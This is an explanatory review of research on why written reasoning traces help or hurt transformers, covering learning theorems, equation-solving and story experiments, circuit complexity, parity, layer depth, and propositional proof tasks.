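According to the third theorem, every edge appears in some trace of at most $2c+1$ steps. That is five steps in the graph just described, although its longest trace has at least 34. In the example with 20 numbers, every edge appears in a trace of at most three steps, such as 1, 7, 12, 20.

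The second and third theorems apply to an order of the contexts that Nadgir and colleagues chose for the proof, so they show how large the savings can be but don't guarantee them for every task. All three theorems describe only what the training data contains, so a network could be trained on every edge and still fail to combine them.

### How much data transformers needed

To see whether real networks combine edges, Nadgir and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with about 800,000 parameters on traces from graphs of 18 different sizes. They counted a trace as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all traces were equally likely. The number of training traces needed to learn 95% of all traces was about

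$$7.1 \times |E|^{1.01}.$$

This is almost exactly proportional to the number of edges, and below the theorem's limit of $20\,|E|$.

Networks needed fewer traces to learn to avoid invalid tokens, with about $105 \times |E|^{0.45}$ required to keep the probability of an invalid next token below 5%. For a graph with 1,000 edges, this formula gives roughly 2,350 traces and the other gives roughly 7,600, so a network can stay on valid paths well before it has learned all of them.

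Networks trained only on short traces also learned much longer ones. However, the training length they needed grew in proportion to the length of the longest trace, while the theorem's $2c+1$ doesn't grow with the vocabulary. The experiments used random orders of the contexts, to which the theorem doesn't apply, so the results don't contradict it, but they suggest that it describes a favorable case.

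Nadgir and colleagues then disguised the structure by cutting each trace into blocks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens and giving each block position its own fixed cipher, which replaced every token with another. With blocks of two, for example, 4344 becomes 4311 if the second block's cipher replaces 4 with 1. The disguise loses no information, so a network that worked out the ciphers would need no more examples than before. But the same edge now looks different in each block, which multiplies the number of edges in the written text. The networks needed more examples as that number grew, because they had learned the transitions as written and gained nothing from the simpler structure underneath. A larger, pretrained network might do better at finding such structure.

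Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) reach a related conclusion in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* for a learner that counts transitions in example traces and picks the most frequent one. If every step follows the same rule, a trace of $T$ steps provides $T$ observations of that rule, and the number of examples needed falls roughly as $1/T$. This reduction disappears if each step has its own rule. Traces may still help when steps are noisy, because noise builds up over a sequence and makes the correct answer harder to identify from outcomes alone.

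### Equations with and without states

Few real problems have short contexts, but a trace can shorten the context each step needs through state emission, which means writing out the full current state so that later steps need not look further back. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* proposed a version of this idea in 2024, before the October paper, and *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens in general as a way to carry a computation from one run of the network to the next.

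Nadgir and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve equations with whole-number solutions. The problems included linear, quadratic and cubic equations as well as word problems. For $-4(2x+13)+10=-122$, the full trace is:

| Operation | State |
|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from both sides | $-4(2x+13) = -132$ |
| Divide both sides by −4 | $2x+13 = 33$ |
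| Subtract 13 from both sides | $2x = 20$ |
| Divide both sides by 2 | $x = 10$ |

One model learned to write the state after every operation, and others learned to write it after every second operation, every third, and so on up to every seventh. Another wrote only the operations, and a baseline model gave the answer directly. Each model trained on 50,000 problems.

Accuracy fell as the current state was written down less often. It was 97.3% with the state written after every operation, and 58.7% with the operations written but no states, barely above the 56.4% for direct prediction.

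A trace that lists only the operations contains no intermediate results. In the example, the model can copy all four numbers in such a trace from the question without doing any arithmetic, so it still has to do the whole calculation at once when it reaches the answer, much as in direct prediction. The experiment therefore varies both how far back the information needed for the next token is and whether the trace contains intermediate results at the same time. A trace that gave only the new right-hand side after each operation (−132, 33, 20, 10) would help to separate the two, because it has the results but not the full state.

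Traces with states are about twice as long, so the model that wrote them also trained on more text. Nadgir and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of training tokens for each type of trace. This left only 24,536 problems for the model that wrote every state, but its accuracy was nearly the same as before. The amount of training text therefore can't explain its advantage. However, the control doesn't equalize the number of useful labels, because only the states show what each operation does to the equation.

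### Problems longer than those in training

The training problems needed at most 12 operations. Without written states, accuracy fell quickly as problems grew longer, even within this range. With a state written after every operation, accuracy stayed mostly stable up to 12 operations and then dropped significantly. Writing the state often therefore helped the model solve the longest problems in the training range but gave it only a limited ability to generalize to longer ones.

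Accuracy drops more sharply in a stricter test. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to track five items as they moved between boxes and to write out the full arrangement as it went. The model was trained on problems of up to 32 moves and was perfect within that range. At 256 moves it got 0.8% of the arrangements right, the rate expected from random guessing. On a related task with training problems of up to 16 moves, accuracy fell to 12% at 32 moves.

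This is a problem for any simple reading of the third theorem, since the model had practiced the same kinds of moves on short problems. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, suggest a reason. Even when each new state depends only on the one before it, an ordinary transformer can still attend to all the earlier states, and it can come to depend on the number of steps it saw in training. They trained a network to follow a path around a graph for 6 steps, and with an ordinary trace it failed when tested on 12.

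The inductive scratchpad addresses this by hiding every state except the latest and renumbering the token positions. The network then produces each state as if the text contained only the question and the previous state. With this change, it could handle the longer paths. The same method let a network trained to add 10-digit numbers add 18-digit numbers at test time. Writing out the state lets the network ignore the earlier text, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it does.

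More capable models need less help. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) gave language models three worked examples with two to four swaps of lettered boxes, then tested them on up to 24 swaps. The traces restated each swap along with the full arrangement. After post-training, Qwen3-14B solved 99.7% of the 24-swap problems, compared with 2.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Without a trace, even the largest models were at chance from four swaps onwards.

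### Inserted steps and inherited errors

Writing the state down often also has a drawback. During testing, Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo the operation or work around it. The table shows results on 1,000 test problems.

| Trace | Chance of replacement at each step | Correct answers | Correct answers despite a random step |
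|---|---|---|---|
| State after every operation | 20% | 333 | 88 |
| State after every operation | 30% | 190 | 65 |
| Operations only | 20% | 473 | 309 |
| Operations only | 30% | 428 | 340 |

The model that wrote every state lost its advantage and did worse than the model that wrote none. Most of its correct answers came from problems where no random step happened to occur.

The detours may be difficult partly because they lead to unfamiliar equations. A random division by 5 can produce $64/5 = -12x/5 - 44/5$, while the program that generated the problems was set up to limit awkward fractions. The training traces also went straight to the solution, so the model had no practice in undoing a step. Adding detours and their reversals to the training traces would show how much of the fragility comes from the training data and how much from the states themselves.

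The operations-only model withstood random steps better because its answers depended less on its trace. Even without random steps, 16.6% of its correct answers followed operations that don't lead to the solution. With random steps, this share rose to as much as 35%. For the model that wrote every state, it was zero without random steps and never more than 3% with them. Nadgir and colleagues checked whether the operations-only model was skipping the random steps or treating them as the correct ones, and found that neither explained the pattern. A model that predicts the answer directly would be completely immune to random steps, so robustness to them is partly a sign that the answer depends little on the trace.

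Each written state was checked in two ways: whether it followed from the previous written state, and whether it followed from the original equation and all the operations so far. After a mistake, models that wrote states frequently usually continued correctly from the wrong equation, which carried the error forward. Models that wrote states rarely were more likely to return to a correct state later. In another test, a state from a different problem was inserted. Models that wrote states frequently tended to solve the inserted equation without using anything before it, as expected if they had learned to work from the latest state.

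Models without this training behave similarly on Xin's box task. Xin replaced one arrangement in each model's own trace with a wrong one and let the model continue. The two versions of Qwen3-14B carried the error to the answer 97% and nearly 100% of the time. No model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of cases.

Large reasoning models recover much more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps, unrelated text and other disturbances into traces on mathematics, science and logic problems. The nine models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing a phrase of doubt such as "wait". Recovery could more than triple the length of the trace. When the researchers paraphrased the trace, which removed many of these phrases, accuracy fell.

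The comparison is inexact because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and because a paragraph of unrelated text is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong arrangement of boxes. Still, these models were trained, directly or through another model, by reinforcement learning that produces long traces with checks and corrections. Inherited errors may therefore reflect training on flawless traces more than how often the state is written down.

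Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing the state moderately often to balance accuracy and robustness. Whether this is good advice depends on how often something disturbs the trace. In their tests without random steps, writing every state was clearly best.

### Stories, and length as an explanation

The second task used stories of 20 actions, in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell each other things. In a short example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves. Julia then moves it to a leather pouch. The question is where Nicholas will look for it, and the answer is the canvas bag, because he doesn't know Julia moved it.

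Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 375 stories and tested it on 252 questions about new ones. They compared three kinds of trace:

| What the model writes | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every line of the story, each followed by the current state | 852 | 86.6% |
| Every line, each followed by a note on what just changed | 648 | 43.8% |
| Only the sentences that affect the answer | 38 | 69.4% |

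Length can't explain these results. The narration in the second row was 17 times as long as the key sentences, yet it led to far less accurate predictions. As the current state was written down less often, accuracy again fell to the level of direct prediction.

The narration is a weaker control for the effect of states because it differs from the state trace in more than one way. Its notes record who is in the room and where an object went, but not what anyone believes, and most of the questions are about beliefs or knowledge. The states include those beliefs and omit details that don't matter for the question. About three quarters of the questions the program generated have only two possible answers. If the test questions had the same mix, random guessing would score about 46%, so the model may have learned almost nothing from narration.

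The key-sentence trace also contains a small state, since it adds the current answer after each copied sentence, as in "answer now: canvas bag". This trace gives a good result with only 38 tokens, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from selecting the right information and keeping it up to date. Writing the full state adds another 17 points.

A correct state isn't always enough, however. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studies language-model agents that issue commands after a history of earlier events. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before a command, the rate of violations fell from 49% to 6%. Placing an accurate table of the current state right before the command did not produce the same drop, even though the model's readout of the state was then almost perfect. The agents also had to work out what to do in that state. The operations in the equation traces provide this information, and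 Nadgir and colleagues did not test states without operations.

### What this changes in the earlier theory

In their April theory, Nadgir and colleagues propose that traces help by making each choice smaller. They assume that the model can identify the plausible next steps. The October paper is about how the model learns those steps.

Splitting a problem into steps is also not enough. The operations-only trace replaces one prediction with several, yet it hardly improved on direct prediction. The April theory can accommodate this result because smaller choices help only if they make the last choice easier. The solution to a linear problem in this task is a whole number from −12 to 12, so a model that has listed every operation but calculated nothing still has 25 possible answers to choose from at the end. Writing out the states makes that final choice easier.

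Nadgir and colleagues compare the Boolean tree to the equation task without states, where traces helped slightly on short problems. But the Boolean traces contain the value of every node on the path, so they are more like equation traces with a state after every operation. Some of the benefit that the April paper attributes to smaller choices could therefore come from the written values. Removing those values would separate the two explanations. The trace for X5 would become "X2, X5=1", with the same branches to choose from but no intermediate result.

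The October theorems don't explain the advantage of traces on the Boolean tree either. They predict large savings when many paths share the same edges, as happens when paths split and later rejoin, but paths in a tree never rejoin. The balanced tree of depth 3 has 39 edges and only 27 paths, so a network that learns the edges has more to learn than one that learns a single bit for each leaf.

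## Doing the deduction inside the network's layers instead

A network can pass intermediate results from one layer to the next without writing anything, but it has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough deduction won't fit. Writing down an intermediate result lets the network continue from there. On this account, writing out steps reduces error because it lets the network perform more operations in sequence.

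Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone rearranges them 20 times. A four-layer transformer that answers directly has only four stages in which to build one result on another. If it writes down the order of the cups after every rearrangement, it runs all four layers at least 20 times, and each run only has to apply one rearrangement to the order it has just written.

A layer can do many things at once, though. The first layer could combine rearrangements 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, leaving ten, and the next could combine those into five. Combining all 20 this way takes five layers, so the number of layers a problem needs depends on how much of the work can happen in parallel.

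### What layers alone can compute

Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in levels. They ask how many levels a circuit needs as the input gets longer, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The table lists the relevant classes of problems, each of which contains the ones above it.

| Class | Circuits allowed | Example |
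|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of levels of AND, OR and NOT gates | Is any bit in this list 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that output the majority value of their inputs | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | Levels that grow with the logarithm of the input length, two inputs per gate | In what order are the five cups? |
| P/poly | Any number of levels | Anything a computer can solve in polynomial time |

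In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant size can solve basic arithmetic tasks if it writes out the steps, but not if it answers directly. Kim and Suzuki (2024) credit this as an early result of this kind in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, find that intermediate steps add little to a transformer's power if their number grows only as $\log n$ for an input of $n$ tokens, but add real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to $n$.

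*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, gives limits on what transformers can solve when they have a fixed number of layers and round every number they compute. Without a trace, they can solve only problems in AC⁰ if the number of digits is fixed, and only problems in TC⁰ if they use fixed-point numbers whose digits can grow with $\log n$. With a trace of polynomial length, even transformers with a fixed number of digits can solve every problem in P/poly.

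The proof of the last result turns a circuit into a trace with one token per gate. For example, in a circuit with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, gate 3 might compute NOT $x_1$ and gate 4 might compute $x_2$ AND gate 3. If $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the trace is "1, 1". At each step, attention fetches the next gate's inputs from the text, and the rest of the network computes that gate's value. The circuit can have any number of levels, because every written value goes back in at the bottom layer.

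A trace of about $\log n$ tokens adds no computing power beyond that of a fixed number of levels, because it has so few possible versions that a circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one whose steps are consistent. A trace of ten binary tokens, for example, has only 1,024 possible versions.

These theorems show that the cup problem is beyond direct prediction only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most complexity theorists believe. They also concern inputs of unbounded length, and for 20 rearrangements, some transformer with enough layers can answer directly. Finally, the theorems establish only that suitable parameters exist, and these may differ for each input length.

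*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares adding layers with writing out steps for questions with a tree structure, such as evaluating a Boolean formula. In its constructions, a transformer can solve a question of size $n$ either with a number of layers that grows as $\log n$ or by writing $n$ tokens. Doubling the size of the question therefore adds a constant number of layers in the first case and doubles the number of tokens in the second.

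### Labels without written steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on serial tasks, with a control relevant to the extra-labels problem in the Boolean tree task. One set of networks learned to give only the final answer, and another learned to write a trace. A third set, the "hint" networks, learned to output each intermediate result at the matching position in the question. In the cups task, they gave the order so far at each rearrangement. The hint networks therefore got the intermediate labels but could not feed a result back in as text.

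On rearrangements of five items, only the networks with traces did well. Without a trace, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five. On addition modulo 7, a problem in TC⁰, hint networks with few layers did well on inputs of moderate length, but networks with traces did much better on long ones. Hint networks always did better than networks trained on the answer alone.

The extra labels helped somewhat on every task, but on the serial tasks they could not make up for the missing steps in a network with few layers.

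### Parity: easy to represent, hard to learn

In a parity problem, the input is a row of bits and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Kim and Suzuki use a version in which only some positions count, and the learner has to work out from examples which ones they are.

Take the input 10110100, and let positions 1, 4, 6 and 7 count. They hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. A trace combines two values at a time, writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

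| Step | Values combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Positions 6 and 7 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| The two results | 0, 1 | 1 |

Parity belongs to TC⁰, so a transformer with enough digits of precision can represent the solution without a written trace, but that solution is hard to find by training. Suppose the answer is the parity of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7, and a learner has identified every position except 7. The parity of the other three bits matches the answer only when bit 7 is 0, which happens half the time. Predicting from those three bits is therefore no more accurate than guessing, so the learner gets no signal that it is closer to the solution.

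With 64 bits, of which 32 count, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets of positions, and any two of them give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. Training adjusts parameters by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Kim and Suzuki use an earlier theorem which bounds how much the gradient can vary from one candidate set to another:

$$\text{variance of the gradient} \le \frac{F^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

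Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates and $F$ limits how sharply the network's output responds to its parameters. With so many candidates, the gradient is nearly the same whichever set is correct, and tiny errors in computing it can hide the difference.

A trace breaks this search into small ones. The first step combines two of the 64 positions, so there are only 2,016 pairs to consider. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer trained on correct traces can learn any such parity in a single update, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples for $d$ bits.

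Their transformer starts with a large advantage because the rule for combining two bits is built in, so it only has to learn which earlier positions to read at each step. The proof that direct training fails also allows worst-case errors in the gradient. The obstacle is specific to this kind of training, since Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, can find the positions from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$.

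The experiment is more informative than the theorem about where the benefit comes from. With 64 bits and 32 relevant positions, the network labeled "direct" still computed 31 intermediate values in sequence on its way to the answer, but training scored only the last of them. It had as many sequential operations as a network that writes a trace, yet it never did better than guessing. A network trained with access to the correct earlier steps solved the problem. The direct network lacked a training signal for the steps in between.

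A third network had labels for every step but had to use its own values for later steps during training. It got better at the intermediate steps but still failed on the final answer, because early mistakes spoiled everything after them. It succeeded once Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocked each level of the calculation until the level below it was producing usable values.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training finds step-by-step solutions to problems that layers alone can't solve, which can't be shown using parity. The proof is for a one-layer transformer that tracks a state through a series of actions, and it includes problems as hard as the cups problem.

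They also find that the type of action determines how well networks handle problems longer than those in training. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any given position to any other. Networks trained on short series of such turns could solve much longer ones. But when the task is to follow one of five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move it from the second place to the fourth. Many actions in the text then look alike at the current step and draw attention away from the relevant one. On this task, networks could handle problems only a constant factor longer than those in training. Training a network repeatedly on its own traces removed much of this limit, since each round doubled the length of the problems it could solve.

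### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Researchers have also looked inside small networks to see how they carry out several steps without writing them out. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) trains a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The network receives the tree's edges in random order, along with the root and a target leaf, and has to output the path from root to leaf.

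Suppose the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, and node 4 also branches to node 13. To choose 8 over 13 as its first output, the network must already have computed that leaf 9 lies below 8. Writing out the path doesn't help with this first choice, which depends on the whole route.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works backward from the leaf:

1. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child, so the entry for 9 now also contains 5.
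2. At the last position of the question, the second layer looks up 9 as a child and fetches its parent, 5.
3. The third layer looks up 5 and fetches 2, the fourth fetches 8, and the fifth fetches the root, 4.

The network now has the route and can output 8. With six layers, this method can handle paths of up to five edges. To test the explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's attention with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the leaf. If the layer only fetches that node, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

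Some paths in these trees have as many as 15 edges. To find these long paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once, using spare positions in the text as working memory, and joins the partial paths in its last layers. It found the complete path in 99.7% of unseen trees.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated this experiment after removing a flaw in the data, and their network did equally well. They also tried a two-layer network, which has too few layers to climb most paths internally. After 50 passes through the data, it got 54% of the paths right. When they asked for the same path in reverse, from leaf to root, a two-layer network reached 99.7% after two passes. Both versions contain the same nodes and supply the same number of labels, but in reverse order each node is the parent of the one just written, so every step is a single lookup. A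 trace therefore helps a network with few layers only if its order makes the next step easy.

The six-layer network did learn from traces in the harder order. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that these traces worked as a graded course. The last nodes of a path are close to the leaf and take only a step or two to find. The network got those right first and the distant ones later, and it solved short paths before long ones. When the training target was only whether the leaf could be reached from the root, the same kind of network stayed at 50 to 60%, close to guessing. (Before they fixed the flaw, which made the numbering of the nodes informative, it had reached 80 to 90%.)

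Maltoni and Ferrara found an even larger contrast with chains of implications. Each question lists five rules such as "A implies B" and asks whether another implication follows from them. A two-layer network trained on 3,072 examples with traces could answer new questions almost perfectly, though only about a fifth of training runs reached that accuracy within 250 passes over the data. A six-layer network trained on 150,000 examples without traces memorized them and did little better than chance on new ones. Six layers are enough to follow five rules using the method Brinkmann and colleagues found, so training again failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

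In an earlier version of this task, a two-layer network succeeded without traces by counting the different letters in the question. Questions with the answer "no" always had one more than questions with the answer "yes".

### Proofs from facts and rules

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, varied the training on traces and the number of layers. Their problems consist of facts, which are statements given as true, and Horn clauses, which are rules that derive one statement from one to three others. The task is to determine whether a further statement, the query, is provable.

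Suppose A and B are facts, and the rules are:

- A and B → C
- C → D
- D and E → F

Applying the rules gives C in the first round and D in the second, so D has a proof depth of 2. F is not provable because nothing establishes E. For unprovable queries, Vompa and Tammet count the rounds until no rule yields anything new. The trace lists the derived statements in order.

This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest polynomial-time problems to speed up by working in parallel. Under standard assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every instance directly.

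Vompa and Tammet trained only on problems with randomly chosen facts and rules, at most 30 statements, and a proof depth of up to 6. They tested on similar random problems and on hierarchical ones, where a program first sorts true and false statements into levels and then builds rules between the levels. Some tests had up to 60 statements or a proof depth of up to 12.

As with the letter counting, a network can often guess the answer to a random problem from surface features. A query is more likely to be provable if many rules lead to it, and in the original data the correlation between provability and the number of such rules was 0.49. Pairing each problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer weakens this correlation. In the example, one could replace C → D with F → D, which makes D unprovable without changing the number of rules that lead to it. Adding such problems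 cut the correlation to 0.13, and cut the correlation between the answer and the total number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02.

The twins lowered the accuracy of networks trained on answers alone by an average of 27.5 points on random problems. This suggests that much of the networks' earlier success came from surface features, and that they learned little else once those features no longer helped.

### Joint training on answers and traces

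In joint training, each question comes with two targets, the direct answer and the written trace. An attention mask keeps each target from using the other, so they share only the question and the network's parameters.

Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer networks in 16 configurations, half of them with joint training. On hierarchical problems within the trained size and proof depth, joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers by 18.9 ± 8.4 points (± is the standard deviation across pairs of matching configurations). Accuracy with a trace hardly changed (−0.8 ± 6.3). Mixing direct answers and traces as separate training examples worked about as well, so the gain doesn't depend on the special format.

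The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on hierarchical problems with up to 30 statements. All results come from one configuration, which included the twins and let the network attend in both directions within the question.

| Training and answer | 8 layers, proof depth up to 6 | 8 layers, proof depth 7–12 | 32 layers, proof depth up to 6 | 32 layers, proof depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
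| Answers only, direct | 65.6 | 53.9 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| Joint, direct | 85.7 | 62.7 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| Joint, with trace | 97.4 | 87.1 | 99.8 | 92.3 |

The difference between the first two rows is due to training on traces, and the difference between the last two is due to writing them at test time. With eight layers, training on traces accounts for 20 of the 32 points between the top and bottom rows at proof depths seen in training. On deeper proofs it accounts for only 9 of 33, and most of the benefit comes from writing the steps. With 32 layers, writing the steps adds almost nothing at depths seen in training but still adds 20 points on deeper proofs.

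Part of the benefit of traces therefore comes from the training signal and part from the steps the network writes when it answers. The training benefit includes the effect of extra labels. Because the rules here change with every question, those labels must help the network learn something about how to apply rules, not just memorize a fixed set of them, as they could in the Boolean tree task.

The first row also shows that extra layers are of little use without this signal, since networks trained on answers alone did no better with 16 or 32 layers than with eight. Joint training gained little in shallow networks, about one point with two layers and three with four on hierarchical problems with a proof depth of 6.

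### From 8 layers to 128

On hierarchical problems with up to 30 statements, direct answers came within one point of traces once the network had 48 layers. This held at every proof depth up to the maximum used in training, and in larger networks of up to 128 layers. Adding attention heads did not make up for having too few layers. With eight layers, no number of heads that Vompa and Tammet tried raised direct accuracy above 93%, while 16 layers reached 96.6%.

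Forty-eight layers is a lot for six rounds of rule application. Vompa and Tammet read out the network's internal state layer by layer and found signs of two methods. When each rule had one premise, the number of layers needed for the answer to appear was roughly $\log_2$ of the proof depth. This would fit a network that merges A → B and B → C into A → C, much as one can combine pairs of cup rearrangements. With three premises per rule, merging quickly becomes unwieldy, and the answer appeared only after about as many layers as there were rounds. Neither method explains why reliable answers took so many more layers, as Vompa and Tammet acknowledge.

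One possible reason is that each layer has to learn rule application separately. In another experiment, Vompa and Tammet ran a single layer eight times in a row. It got 95.9% of hierarchical problems right, compared with 89.1% for eight different layers of the same design. A trace has the same advantage, since the same network carries out every written step.

Using more layers instead of written steps also makes training take longer. The eight-layer network took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the 128-layer network took around two weeks.

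On hierarchical problems with a proof depth of 7 to 12, traces still gave higher accuracy than direct answers at every size. With 128 layers, accuracy was 98.3% with traces and 93.2% with direct answers. Direct-answer accuracy had dropped from 81.8% at 64 layers to 77.8% at 96, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

On random problems with up to 60 statements, twice as many as in training, direct answers were instead more accurate. On the deeper proofs among them, the 128-layer network got 88.9% right directly and 81.0% with a trace. Traces grow with the number of statements that the rules can derive as well as with proof depth, while a direct answer is always one token long. On these problems, the network may therefore have had to write much longer traces than any it was trained on.

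## Propositional proofs where direct prediction wins

Direct prediction beat traces by a much wider margin in an experiment with formal proofs. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements of propositional logic are true. Writing a trace raised accuracy by about 40 points on one kind of statement and lowered it by almost 50 on another.

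### Statements and their traces

A propositional statement combines variables such as $p$ and $q$ and the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). A statement counts as true here only if it holds whatever values its variables take. For example, $p \to q \lor p$ is true, but $p \to q$ is false because it fails when $p$ is true and $q$ is false.

Tong and colleagues built a dataset called PITA, with over 23 million such statements. A program searches for a proof of each one. After every step, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, provides the new proof state, which lists the assumptions so far and what remains to be proved. The record of this search is the trace. For $p \to q \lor p$, it might look like this:

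| Step | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 0: prove $p \to q \lor p$ |
| Assume $p$ | 1: given $p$, prove $q \lor p$ |
| Try the left side | 2: given $p$, prove $q$ |
| Backtrack | 1: given $p$, prove $q \lor p$ |
| Try the right side | 3: given $p$, prove $p$ |
| Use the assumption | 4: complete |
| Verdict | True |

The failed attempt to prove $q$ stays in the trace. If every branch of the search fails, the verdict is "false".

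Task depth is the number of different proof states the search goes through after the start, including dead ends, so it is four in this example. Task breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, where size means the number of variables and constants. Renaming variables or swapping the two sides of an "or" doesn't make a new statement. With "implies" as the only connective, these rules give ten statements of size two, such as $p \to p$ and $p \to \bot$. (The paper lists six, because it leaves out those that combine a variable with a constant.)

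PITA has four families of statements. The last column divides each family's total tokens by its number of statements.

| Family | Content | Statements | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | All three connectives, up to 5 variables and constants | 3.6 million | 390 |
| IMPLY | Only "implies", up to 7 variables and constants | 11 million | 1,050 |
| OR | One variable implies a list of variables joined by "or" | 8.7 million | 9,000 |
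| PHP | Pigeonhole problems | 51,000 | 20,000 |

FULL and IMPLY are broad and mostly shallow, like the round loaf in the paper's title. OR and PHP are narrow, and PHP is by far the deepest. Its statements are about which pigeons must share a hole. With $p_{ij}$ for "pigeon $i$ is in hole $j$", a very small statement of this kind would be

$$(p_{11} \lor p_{12}) \land p_{22} \to p_{12} \land p_{22}.$$

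In words, if pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 2 and pigeon 2 is in hole 2, then they share hole 2. This is false, because pigeon 1 can be in hole 1.

### The reversal

Tong and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They trained one version of each model to write the trace and then the verdict, and another to give only the verdict. Both versions trained on about 80,000 statements whose proofs were no longer than the median for their family. The test statements had longer proofs.

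Accuracy measured only the verdict, so a correct verdict counted even after a faulty trace. The models used greedy decoding, and a response with no verdict within 32,000 tokens counted as wrong.

Both versions did well on new statements within the training range. On longer proofs, the better method depended on the family. The table gives percentages for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, except for PHP, where it gives them for the 7-billion-parameter model because larger ones were too expensive to train.

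| Family | Direct, accuracy | Trace, accuracy | Traces with no verdict | Direct, balanced accuracy | Trace, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 | 79.7 | 87.9–88.9 |
| IMPLY | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 | 59.1 | 66.6–69.6 |
| OR | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 96.2–97.1 |
| PHP | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 90.5 | 33.8–59.4 |

Tong and colleagues describe the gap on PHP as up to 50 points. They found the same reversal in the Gemma and Llama models.

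Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones. It matters most for IMPLY, where 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were. The direct model had learned to answer "true" most of the time and recognized only 27% of the false statements. Using balanced accuracy shrinks the advantage of traces on IMPLY from 42 points to between 8 and 11. The trace results are ranges because the saved data don't include which of the unfinished traces were for true statements. Most of the apparent gain on IMPLY therefore comes from traces making the model less likely to default to "true".

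After this correction, direct prediction still beats traces in all four families. On OR, though, the difference is only three or four points, so the evidence that traces can do serious harm depends on PHP.

### Traces that never finish

Tong and colleagues observe that models with traces generally gave fewer wrong verdicts than direct models. On PHP, models with traces gave about 14 wrong verdicts per 100 statements and direct models about 17, but about half of the traces ended without a verdict. Among the traces that finished, about 72% had the right verdict, compared with 83% of direct answers.

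If the unfinished traces had been right as often as the finished ones, accuracy on PHP would have been 72% instead of 37%, still 11 points below direct prediction. The estimate is lower, about 62%, when based on the results for true and false statements, which average the runs differently. Failure to finish would then explain 25 to 36 points of the 47-point gap. The real share may be smaller, since the traces that finished were probably for easier statements.

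An unfinished trace doesn't necessarily contain a logical mistake. In one PHP example, the model reproduced the correct trace for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. It never reached a verdict, although the correct trace fits well within the token limit.

Models can also get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on competition mathematics problems. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeated itself endlessly in 30% of its answers, while the 32-billion-parameter model whose traces it was trained on did so in only 4%. If the small model had learned those traces perfectly, it would have looped no more often than the larger one, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

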